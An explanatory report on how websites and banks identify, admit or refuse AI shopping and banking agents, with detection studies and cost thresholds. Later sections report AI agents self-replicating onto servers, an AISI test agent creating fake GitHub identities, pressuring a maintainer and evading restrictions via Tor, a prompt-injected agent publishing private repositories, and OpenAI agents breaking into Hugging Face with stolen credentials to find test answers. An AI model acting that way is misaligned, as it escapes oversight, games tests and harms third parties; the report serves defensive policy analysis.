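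Removal can also be slow. If the club drops an agent for misbehaving, a shop with yesterday's copy will keep admitting it until the next download. The draft lets registry keepers send a notice when they add or remove an entry, but does not require them to. Guerreiro and colleagues also allow private registries that only authorised services can read, which would protect a hobbyist who doesn't want to appear on a public list. An agent's operator might then be unable to check whether the agent was listed.

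### One list, several, or the shop's own

A central list saves everyone work. The hobbyist applies once, and every shop that relies on the list can recognise her. The keeper also sees traffic across many sites, so it can notice an agent that guesses passwords at fifty shops but tries only twice at each. But if the keeper wrongly rejects her, she is shut out of all those shops.

With competing lists, she needs only one keeper to accept her, provided the shops import that keeper's list. If a shop imports lists L₁ to Lₙ and admits every agent that appears on at least one, the set of agents it admits is

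A = L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ.

If a shop admits any agent that appears on at least one of several allowlists, adding a list can only increase the number of agents admitted, so the least careful list keeper sets the standard. An ownerless model running on rented computers would need to get past only one keeper. The shop could require an agent to appear on two lists, but a hobbyist would then have to convince two keepers to list their agent.

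Visa and Mastercard already run programmes that help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*. Both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate the agents, so Visa could accept a signature that Cloudflare does not, or the reverse. Amazon could also come to keep a different kind of allowlist. The registry format was developed partly to pass Cloudflare the separate keys that Amazon plans for AgentCore's customers. A list of those keys would show mainly that an agent's operator has an account with Amazon.

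Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, puts less weight on whether an agent is on a list and more on what it is trying to do. Maynard advises Akamai's customers to set rules for each part of a site, so that an agent can browse the catalogue freely while the shop assesses every checkout attempt for risk. He considers it especially risky to exempt an agent from checks because it looks familiar. Sites today mostly recognise agents by their pattern of headers and behaviour, so any bot that imitates the pattern well enough gets the same exemption. A cryptographic signature is far harder to imitate, but many consumer agents don't send one. Cloudflare's customers can also set rules for individual pages, although Cloudflare advises most sites to allow verified bots and agents as a baseline.

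Akamai's retail customers had mostly not yet chosen a policy. Akamai's July 2026 report found that commerce companies monitored more than 90% of AI bot activity without taking any other action, and allowed about three-quarters of the rest without restriction.

A shop can also keep its own list. eBay does something close to this by contract. Its user agreement, Engadget reports, forbids agents that buy on a customer's behalf unless eBay has given permission. A shop with its own list doesn't have to follow anyone else's categories and can admit the hobbyist after a short email exchange. But the hobbyist would have to write to every shop separately, so an agent that compares prices at 200 shops would need 200 such exchanges. Signatures that work without prior arrangement were supposed to solve this problem.

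### Choosing which valid signatures count

Anyone can sign without permission, so the protocol itself is open. It becomes closed when someone decides which valid signatures count and a shop refuses the others.

The hobbyist's agent uses the same key and sends the same request, with a valid signature, the day before Cloudflare lists it and the day after. A shop that follows Cloudflare's default for unverified bots refuses the agent before the listing and admits it afterward, provided the shop's owner allows agents.

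The protocol does not require sites to refuse an agent on its first day. When Cloudflare's engineers proposed the registry format in 2025, they described admitting everyone as the default for signed requests, as it is for network addresses. A site would slow down or contact an operator only if that operator sent too much traffic. The block on unverified bots comes from Cloudflare's products. Agent Community describes the programme behind the block as both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

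The choice matters more when more services follow the same keeper. If the photography club leaves someone out, a few shops may turn them away. Cloudflare's decisions can reach more than 20% of web domains, and Lee and Becker call the threat of losing trusted status across all of them "a deterrent with teeth". The status doesn't apply to sites outside Cloudflare's network, and site owners inside it can override the defaults. For instance, a shop could give unknown signers a low request limit instead of refusing them, which would be enough for an agent looking at a few cameras.

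## Telling unsigned agents from people

A shop that wants to refuse unsigned agents has to tell them apart from people, who don't sign their requests either. In practice, it refuses unsigned visitors that look automated and treats an agent that doesn't look automated like a human customer.

Maynard uses the term *silent agent* for automation that works through an ordinary browser or a customer's session without an identity anyone can check. It may be a legitimate assistant, an assistant exceeding its instructions, or a malicious bot posing as a legitimate one. His examples include Meta's Muse, though a small share of its requests now carry signatures, and Instinct, a consumer agent that operates a cloud desktop with its user's stored passwords. OpenAI's Dots agents are silent only when they run on the customer's computer, so a shop can't simply keep a list of silent products.

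Muse gives websites very little information to identify it by. A robots.txt rule has to name the software it refuses. On September 22, 2026, Amazon's file disallowed 99 named agents from the whole site, but it could not name Muse because Meta has published no name for it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Muse uses a real Chromium browser, and Meta said its browsing "will appear as your activity". According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Amazon has a similar complaint about Perplexity's Comet, which identifies itself as ordinary Chrome.

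### The signals and where they weaken

A service has to estimate whether an unsigned visitor is automated. It can start with the visitor's network address, but this doesn't help with an agent on a customer's laptop, because the agent uses the customer's own address. A person's address can also look suspicious. VPNs send many customers' traffic through shared addresses, and Engadget notes that VPN users may have to pass Google's reCAPTCHA test when that traffic resembles automation.

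The browser provides more clues. When it opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, which vary between programs. Code on the page can then read details such as the screen size and installed fonts. Together these details form a *fingerprint*, which can expose a simple script that identifies itself as Chrome. But an agent that works through the customer's actual copy of Chrome has the same fingerprint as the customer.

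Behaviour is more useful in that case. The agent still has to type, scroll and click, and it may do so differently from a person. But a service needs time to observe this, and one session can contain both human and agent behaviour. For example, a customer might log in and choose a camera herself, then ask her agent to fill in the delivery address.

A service can also set a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Many challenges now run mostly in the background. Cloudflare's version, Turnstile, runs nearly 3 billion times a day and adjusts how much each visitor has to do, according to Elmore and Wolters's *Introducing Precursor*. But current models can solve many of the puzzles, and in a shared session the customer may have passed the challenge before the agent took over.

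Cloudflare launched Precursor in July 2026 to deal with this problem. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026) compares an ordinary challenge to a test at the door, after which the service assumes the visitor is good. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) describes how Precursor instead keeps scoring the visitor's behaviour and rechecks whether an earlier pass should still count. It adds a script to every page a participating site serves, which CyberInsider calls a significant expansion of monitoring. A site doesn't know in advance which visitors are people, so it has to monitor them all.

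These methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff. The writer Molly White, whom Willison (2024) quotes, argues that any limit will let some bots in and keep some people out. Suppose a shop receives H visits from people and A visits from unsigned agents. If it catches a fraction t of the agents and wrongly flags a fraction f of the people, then people make up

fH / (fH + tA)

of the visitors it refuses. To take invented numbers, let there be 9,700 visits from people and 300 from agents in a day. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would refuse 285 agents and 97 people. About a quarter of the refusals would hit people, even though the detector sounds accurate.

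### What the fingerprinting studies found

In 2026, three research teams tested whether a website could recognise AI browsing agents that don't identify themselves. Each team built a website, sent agents and people to it, and trained a program to label the visits.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compares seven agents, run 1,000 times each on three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum), with 56 students who used their own computers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,383 visits from six agents, several older automation tools, and people using the researchers' two Linux machines. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers six agents, run 30 times each, along with 30 people and three traditional crawlers.

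| Study | Score from limited signals | Score from the fullest set |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.82 (browser fingerprint) | 1.00 (browser and behaviour) |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 60% (address), 45% (encrypted connection), 93% (browser) | 99.3% (all three) |
| Kang and colleagues | 77% (encrypted connection), 82% (request headers) | 100% (these plus timing and behaviour) |

The percentages are the share of visits the program labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues' figures are F1 scores, which combine how often the program's labels were right with how many visits of each kind it found; a perfect score is 1. All of these scores also count confusing one agent with another as an error, so they don't directly measure how often a shop would mistake customers for agents.

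Behaviour separated people from agents most clearly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, people typed more slowly and less evenly than the agents and moved the pointer continuously between clicks. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" modes some software advertises often introduced inconsistencies that made agents easier to detect.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well a shop could tell agents from people. When Wang and colleagues trained their program on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score from behaviour alone fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents had repeatedly used the same few machines, so the program may partly have recognised the machines. The same concern applies to Kang and colleagues' study, whose human participants all used a laptop belonging to the researchers.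 When the team removed details that could reveal the source, the score for recognising people by their encrypted connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the behavioural score stayed perfect.

The samples of people were also small. Kang and colleagues' full program misclassified none of their 30 participants, but that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9.5%. A shop with 10,000 human visitors a day could therefore wrongly refuse hundreds of them. Students may also be unrepresentative. Someone who navigates by keyboard or dictates text may hardly move the pointer, which could make them look like an agent.

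These programs need time to observe a visitor, which limits how a shop can use them. Kang and colleagues' program scored just over 60% after three requests. Wang and colleagues' best version needed about a minute of activity before its score levelled off. An agent checking one price could leave before then, but one that fills a basket and pays would give the shop more to observe.

The tools that websites already use did much worse than the research programs. Fayolle and colleagues put their test sites behind nine sets of defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, got past all nine, as did Anthropic's Claude for Chrome when it ran on one of the two models tested. Both ran on the user's own machine, where the researchers found agents hardest to identify.

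When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, the controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the controls probably worked because Manus had identified itself. Cloudflare has since introduced Precursor and separate settings for agents, so its current products may do better.

### Permitted agents caught by bot defences

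Bot defences also stop agents that a website wants to admit, as happened with Muse at Walmart and with permitted agents at Zillow. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluation company EquiStamp, says in VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026) that AI agents trigger the safeguards companies set up against bots and programs that try to defraud or hack them.

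There may be many more such cases. Users told reporters that agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, and Reddit posts described Google blocking accounts that used Muse, citing "suspicious activity". Outsiders can't easily tell whether these companies chose to block the agents or their bot filters did it automatically. These are individual reports, so they don't establish a rate of mistaken blocking.

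If Muse signed all its requests, Walmart could solve its problem fairly easily by exempting that signature. Without signatures, Walmart could only exempt visitors that look like Muse, which is the risky kind of exemption Maynard warns against. A shop can therefore agree to admit an agent but have no safe way to recognise it.

Maynard describes agents that log in to bank accounts with passwords the customers gave them. Even if a bank can tell that software made a transfer, the request doesn't show whether the customer asked for it.

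### Tests that only an AI should pass

Some researchers have reversed the CAPTCHA, asking a caller to prove that it is an AI agent. This could help on a service built for agents, where people might pose as agents or simple scripts might flood the system with junk. A signature can't prove that a caller is an agent, since scripts can sign too.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, use reading speed. The caller gets three technical passages, one after another, and has 15 seconds to answer a question about each. Later passages refer back to earlier ones, so the caller also has to remember them. A person would need at least

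T = L/r + d + A/w

seconds per passage, where L is the passage's length, r is reading speed, d is the time to make a decision, A is the answer's length and w is typing speed. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With an average passage of 682 tokens, a reading speed of 5 tokens a second, 0.35 seconds to decide, and a 10-token answer typed at 0.9 tokens a second, the minimum is about 148 seconds.

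The experiment covered one agent, Claude Code, in 20 sessions. Its median time was 7.1 seconds per passage, and it stayed within the limit in 18 sessions. But some sessions ended early after a wrong answer, leaving only 47 of a possible 60 timed answers, so fewer than 18 sessions can have passed the whole test. No people took the test, and the human times came from calculations and simulations.

A later study, *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), focuses on telling agents from scripts. Xu and Li generate a long report and a question about it from templates, so the service can compute the answer but the caller has to read the text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two scripts that relied on word matching and fixed patterns answered 21% and 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per question, which costs little for a single question but could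 make mass abuse more expensive.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a test, using 720 visits to a shopping site by 12 people, several scripts and several agents. Four classification methods averaged 95.8% accuracy on a task they had not seen in training. They sometimes confused scripts with agents but never confused either with people, though the test data included only four people.

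Passing one of these tests is fairly good evidence that a language model took part. It does not show who runs the model or what they intend, and Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent can pass. A caller could also use a model for the test and a script for everything afterwards, unless the service repeats the test.

The tests are even less help to a shop that wants to find silent agents among its customers, because a person will normally fail them and an agent posing as a person has no reason to pass. The hobbyist could pass a test to enter a section reserved for agents without applying to Cloudflare, but the ownerless model could do the same.

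### Whether everyone would have to prove something

Suppose the camera shop wants to refuse every unsigned agent. Some will look like people, and a stricter cutoff that catches more of them would also refuse more customers. The shop's only remaining option is to ask every visitor for something that people have and unsigned agents don't, such as a token from a genuine phone. But it would also refuse people who couldn't provide one.

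Canal expects more of the web to require proof that visitors are human, with even supermarket sites making shoppers go through several steps. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that future defences may rely more on cryptographic attestation and on hardware that verifies a device. Proofs that don't reveal a person's name could reduce the resulting loss of privacy.

Even if every customer proved she was human, the shop could not fully enforce the rule, because a customer could pass the check and then hand her browser to an agent. The shop would know that a person had started the session, which might be enough if it wanted someone to hold responsible, but it wouldn't know who was clicking. To find out, it would have to keep asking her for proof or monitor the whole session.

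Most shops don't need to catch every agent. If the problem is 5,000 page views an hour, a shop can limit the rate for any visitor, human or not. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports that Cloudflare itself now doubts that the distinction matters much. A shop can also wait until checkout to test visitors, as Maynard advises, because by then it has more behaviour to judge and customers expect to enter payment details. Banks need stricter controls on transfers, but their customers already have to log in. Imperfect detection can still stop a particular product, as when Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 even though Muse didn't identify itself.

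A service needs to demand proof from everyone only if it tries to exclude all unsigned agents from pages that anonymous people may visit. Detecting some of these agents is enough to reduce traffic or protect a checkout, but it is a much weaker defence against an escaped or ownerless model, which may have a strong reason to look like a customer. A hobbyist's agent is easier to detect because its owner hasn't thought to disguise it.

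## When refusing unsigned agents is worth the cost

When a service detects an unsigned agent, refusing it may do more harm than good, depending on how likely the agent is to be harmful and what it has come to do. A short calculation with illustrative dollar amounts and percentages shows how these two factors interact.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that an unsigned agent is harmful, H the harm a service averts by refusing a harmful agent, and B the benefit people lose when it refuses a legitimate one. Refusing every unsigned agent does more good than harm, on average, if

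pH > (1 − p)B,

which is the same as

p > B / (B + H).

The camera shop might value a legitimate agent's visit to a product page at B = $0.05 and put the cost of a harmful visit, in server time and copied content, at H = $0.10. The threshold is then 33%, so the shop should let unsigned agents read its pages unless more than a third of those agents are harmful.

For a bank deciding whether to let unsigned agents transfer money, B might be $2, since a customer can still log in and send the money herself if the bank refuses her agent. H might be $2,000. That gives a threshold of about 0.1%, so the bank should refuse unsigned agents if two in a thousand would make a harmful transfer.

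Refusal averts less harm when harmful agents can get in another way, for example by passing as customers or by using valid credentials. If a fraction s of them do, the threshold becomes

p > B / (B + (1 − s)H).

With s = 90%, refusing a harmful agent prevents only $200 in losses for the bank on average, and the bank's threshold rises to about 1%. The shop's threshold for reading a page rises to 83%. So even if most harmful agents get around it, refusing can still be worthwhile for transfers, but it almost never is for ordinary pages.

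A service can also use a milder safeguard than refusal. Suppose the bank asks the customer to approve each transfer on her phone, which takes $0.10 worth of her effort and stops 90% of harmful transfers. That check is worthwhile if at least one agent in 18,000 is harmful. It also reduces the expected harm per harmful agent to $200, so the bank would gain from refusing agents outright only if p were above about 1%.

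### How much a missing signature tells

The probability p depends on how common harmful agents are, and also on how many legitimate agents sign. Suppose that 2% of all agents are harmful and that 95% of the harmful ones are unsigned. If 60% of legitimate agents are unsigned too, then

p = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.60) ≈ 3%.

Out of 10,000 agents, the service would see 190 harmful unsigned ones and 5,880 legitimate unsigned ones. A missing signature then raises the probability that an agent is harmful only from 2% to 3%. But if 5% of legitimate agents are unsigned, the service would see 190 harmful unsigned agents and only 490 legitimate ones, and p would be 28%.

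The table compares these two probabilities with the thresholds for three actions.

| Action | B | H | Threshold | If p = 3% | If p = 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page | $0.05 | $0.10 | 33% | Admit | Admit |
| Place a small order | $3 | $60 | 5% | Admit | Refuse |
| Transfer money | $2 | $2,000 | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse |

For the order, the shop now has a reason to refuse the hobbyist's agent because other people have started signing, even though her agent is the same in both columns and there are just as many harmful agents. Each operator that signs makes the remaining unsigned agents look a little worse, which gives the next operator a reason to sign. Anyone who can't easily sign, or would rather not have a permanent identifier, faces growing pressure.

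In autumn 2026 the web was much closer to the 3% case. So many legitimate agents didn't sign that a missing signature was weak evidence of anything.

Harmful operators can also sign their agents, because anyone with a domain can publish a key. If half of the harmful agents signed in the scenario where nearly all legitimate ones do, p for an unsigned agent would be 17% instead of 28%. A signature would also be weaker evidence that an agent is legitimate.

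On these numbers, the chance that a signed agent is harmful is about 0.25% when 60% of legitimate agents are unsigned, and 0.11% when 5% are. Both are above the bank's 0.1% threshold for money transfers, so the bank should refuse signed agents too, unless the signature can be traced to someone who would cover the loss.

### What a self-exfiltrated model would lose

A model that has escaped from its developer needs accounts, money and computing power to keep running, and services can withhold all of these. A single page view or order is of little use to it. Qu and colleagues describe accounts tied to a verified identity as a choke point, even for agents that can pay their own costs.

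Refusals would also reduce such an agent's earnings, which may barely cover its costs. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects self-sustaining agents to compete for online gig work until it pays them only enough to keep running. If he is right, losing even a few customers could leave many of them operating at a loss.

No individual marketplace has much reason to help, though. If an ownerless model sells it a decent blog post, the marketplace loses nothing, even if the model spends the money on another copy of itself. If the marketplace counts only its own losses, H is close to zero and it would never refuse, so the case for refusing has to rest on harm to other people.

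Testing can partly show how much identity checks would hinder an escaped model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began this work with RepliBench, a set of tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet. In one task, a model signs up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it has to pass a simple version of the "know your customer" check that banks run on new clients, by generating a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake ID. In the first tests, in 2025, models failed the bank-style check completely but could handle cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency.

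Models improved quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled more with installing copies and keeping them running. This weakens the case for refusal, which mostly obstructs the steps that models found easier. But the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

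Experiments from 2026 suggest that a model might not need to rent computers. Air and colleagues had models break into a test server and install a working copy of an open-weight model there. Claude Opus 4.6 managed this in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The best open-weight model copied itself in 33% of its runs. It also spread through three more machines in under three hours without human help.

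These targets were much easier to attack than most real servers. Each had a deliberate weakness and no other defences, and the researchers told the model where to find it. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable hardware would probably be the main obstacle in practice. Still, a model that takes over a computer this way doesn't open an account or pay a bill, so a cloud provider's allowlist wouldn't stop it.

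In a study published on October 12, 2026, Anthropic tested a similar route through household devices. It ran one model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, and another small model set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* (2026). Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the steps separately but struggled to complete the sequence, The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the study to finish the whole process, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026), although Anthropic had made it easier to get into each device.

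Anthropic projected that a model small enough for such devices could replicate on its own by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

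A broader review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative. That rating is based on two 2025 studies with conflicting results, one of them RepliBench, so it may understate what newer models can do. But the review's main reservation also applies to the newer work. No experiment has yet shown a model acquiring resources, avoiding detection and growing for long while people try to stop it.

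The protection an identity check gives also depends on how strict it is. In July 2026 an agent that AISI was testing, with internet access on and some safeguards off, created several fake identities on the software platform GitHub and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that the agent got around some of GitHub's network restrictions by using Tor, which hides where traffic comes from. It also left accounts behind for other agents, some of which used them. A maintainer stopped the code by reading it and rejecting it. An account that requires little more than an email address is therefore not much of an obstacle, but a bank's identity check probably still is.

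Cryptocurrency weakens even the check that banks provide. Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of cloud computing and model access already accept it, so an agent could pay them without a bank account. They conclude that central control can make self-sustaining agents rarer but can't prevent them altogether.

An agent that survives by copying itself has to start copies faster than others shut them down. A cloud provider that demands identification slows the copying without having to find any copies. If the copying slows enough, the population shrinks.

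### The banks' refusals of October 2026

On October 13, 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. He named Muse and Instinct and cited the risk of "rogue agents". Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab took similar positions three days later, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents.

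The banks worry most about customers who give an agent their password. The agent then has all the customer's permissions, with no limits of its own, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) describes an interview in which Bank of America gave another reason. The bank is restricting agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

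There was little evidence of harm at the time. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond their instructions, but neither Axios nor Reuters had confirmed that any customer lost money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually catch and block these transactions. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

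This doesn't show that the banks were wrong. With a threshold of 0.1%, a bank would need to watch thousands of transfers to learn whether agents were safe enough. Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money, so it would take one to two years to see even 1,000. Because Schwab blocks them, it also never finds out how many would have gone wrong.

The banks also have a commercial motive. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%, and an agent could move a customer's spare cash automatically. Apollo Global Management's chief economist warned about this before the refusals. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks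 outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' funds to increase their yield. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm wanted control over "authentication and the experience", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. Authentication is a security reason, but control over the experience sounds more like a business one.

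This motive affects the calculation because the customer and the bank would value B differently. A customer with $10,000 in a checking account at 0.1% could earn about $320 more per year at 3.3%. If she would never get around to moving the money herself, B is $320 for her instead of $2, and with H still at $2,000 her threshold is about 14%. For the bank, that $320 is mostly a cost it avoids by refusing, so she could reasonably want to take a risk that the bank refuses on her behalf.

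Wells Fargo chose not to block agents outright. Its terms from November 24, 2026 treat whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer, who uses it at her own risk. That reduces the harm to Wells Fargo but doesn't make a bad transfer less likely. JPMorgan blocks agents now, and its terms from January 2027 will also make the customer responsible for anything an agent does with her access.

### Different rules for different actions

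None of these banks has shut agents out completely. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share account data through open banking providers such as Plaid, which connect outside software to bank accounts. An agent can read a balance this way but can't pay a bill. Schwab is building a connection that would let agents check balances and do research, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. The connection will use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The protocol doesn't prevent transfers, so Schwab has to block them itself.

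Read-only access roughly matches the thresholds, since reading usually does less damage than moving money. But Maynard points out that an agent can read an account in one place and act on the information in another. Many useful actions are neither reading nor paying, such as rescheduling a booking, redeeming a reward or changing an address. Changing an address moves no money, but it may send the customer's next bank card to a stranger.

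Maynard therefore advises companies to decide separately for each function of a site. He accepts that blocking agents at login and at money transfers may be right for now, but thinks that blocking them everywhere mostly drives customers away. He argues that people whose agent fails will go to a site that works rather than conclude that the agent needs better credentials. Akamai sells the tools for setting such rules and so benefits from this advice, but the thresholds above also support it. A single rule for a whole site would be either far too strict for product pages or far too lax for payments.

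Amazon took a blunter approach and cut Muse off from its store on September 20, 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon said that Muse appeared to store customers' passwords. Storing passwords is a good reason to keep an agent out of customers' accounts, but a much weaker reason to stop it from looking up prices.

Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, lets compatible browser agents fill in checkout details and submit an order once the buyer has confirmed it. Engadget reports that Shopify returns control to the shopper for any step that requires authentication. Like the phone approval in the bank example, this removes much of the risk while the agent still does most of the work.

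Researchers proposed varying the rule by action well before Muse existed. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues thought identification was most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts real people. They suggested that payment services admit an agent without an ID but limit how often it can act. Hadfield and colleagues compare varying the rule to the way people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would require more from an agent for actions such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials.

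Renting chips belongs on that list, even though a fraudulent rental may cost the cloud provider very little, because the computing power could keep a harmful agent running and most of the harm would fall on others. By contrast, a camera shop would barely hinder an escaped model by refusing to show it product pages.

### Whether refusal pushes agents into crime

Ball warns that self-sustaining agents will turn to crime if they can't get lawful work, and this is also his main objection to banning them outright. He compares such a ban to the war on drugs, in which prohibition made many of the drug trade's problems worse.

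Hadfield and colleagues make a similar point about money. An agent that can't use ordinary payment systems might switch to cryptocurrency, which requires no identification, has less oversight, and doesn't allow payments to be reversed. A bank's refusal would then leave the authorities knowing less about what the agent was doing.

The threshold formula can include this effect. Let H′ be the average harm that a refused harmful agent goes on to do elsewhere. For society as a whole, refusal is worthwhile if

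p > B / (B + H − H′).

If H is $2,000 and H′ is $1,500, the threshold for a transfer rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. If H′ is as large as H, refusing never helps overall, although it still protects the bank that refuses.

H′ is hard to estimate. The objection is strongest for an agent that would prefer lawful work but can't get any. An agent that cares only about revenue may turn to crime whether or not anyone refuses it, because crime sometimes pays better. Qu and colleagues worry that even agents released for harmless purposes could drift into illegal work for this reason. The objection also doesn't apply to most unsigned agents that services encounter today. For example, a hobbyist whose price checker stops working will probably give up on it.

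Ball would refuse agents selectively. He would give each agent a persistent identifier, even if it has no human behind it, and let the lawful ones trade. Agents that commit crimes would lose access to the legitimate economy, and the authorities would freeze their assets. He would also bar ownerless agents from some activities, such as buying houses or operating heavy machinery. Because lawful agents could trade, they would have something to lose by turning to crime, unlike agents that every service already refuses.

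Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train their models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has authorised its use. This could help with models that stay on their developers' servers, but it would help much less with open-weight models because, as Air and colleagues note, anyone can remove safety training by fine-tuning.

Ball's proposal has the same gap. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level the way a bank can freeze an account. The threat of exclusion also depends on how many companies take part. If nine cloud providers turn away a blacklisted agent, it can still use a tenth that accepts cryptocurrency without asking questions.

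## Harmful activity that arrives with valid credentials

Refusing unattested agents doesn't stop a harmful agent that carries a credential the service accepts. Someone may have stolen that credential or rented an account on a platform that supplies it. Text on a web page may have misled an honest agent, or a developer's own agent may have done something nobody asked for. In each case the service checks the credential correctly and lets the agent in.

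### What the shop sees

Suppose a thief obtains a customer's access token, a string of characters that software sends in place of a password. Most such tokens work for whoever holds them, from any machine. When the thief places an order, the camera shop receives a valid token for a real account, so the order looks like it came from the customer.

Agents increase the number of tokens that thieves can find, because an agent needs credentials for the services it uses and people often keep these in ordinary files. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a count of 28.65 million secrets newly leaked on public GitHub pages in 2025. Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 were valid.

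Thieves used stolen accounts long before agents existed. In the year to August 2026, 88% of cyber incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including the misuse of valid accounts. This figure comes from the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as described in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The 88% figure doesn't show how common account misuse is by itself.

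A token shows which account a request belongs to, while a Web Bot Auth signature shows which operator sent it. A shop that required both from every agent would stop a thief who had only the token. But the thief could open an account with a company that rents out browsers for agents and use the token there. The company would sign his requests, and the shop would receive a valid token with a trusted signature.

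An ownerless model could also rent such an account if it can pay and get through the sign-up form. The shop in effect agrees to admit anyone the platform accepts when it trusts the platform's signature.

Criminals also buy access to models. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". A reseller lets a buyer use a developer's model without an account in the buyer's name, which hides the buyer from the developer. The buyer's agent still doesn't usually get a signature, because its web requests come from the buyer's own computer. It would get one only if the reseller sold a product like ChatGPT agent, in which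 OpenAI runs the browser as well as the model. Attackers who use open models don't need a developer's account.

An honest customer's agent can also do harm through *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In a 2025 case Ganesan describes, someone posted a malicious message in a public GitHub project. An agent read the message, opened its user's private projects and published their contents. The agent had a genuine token that covered every project its user could reach, so GitHub could not have detected the attack from the credential.

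### Whose accounts carried the Hugging Face intrusion

During an internal test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI signs some of its agents' requests, but these agents reached Hugging Face largely through other people's accounts and computers.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and passed them to other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents also stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account at another service, which OpenAI does not name, using a credential that its owner had already exposed. They launched much of the attack from the cloud provider Modal, where a customer had left an application open to anyone, though Modal's own platform stayed secure.

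In its July updates, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents accessed four accounts at four services besides Hugging Face. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also used public tools such as screenshot services and sites for sharing text snippets.

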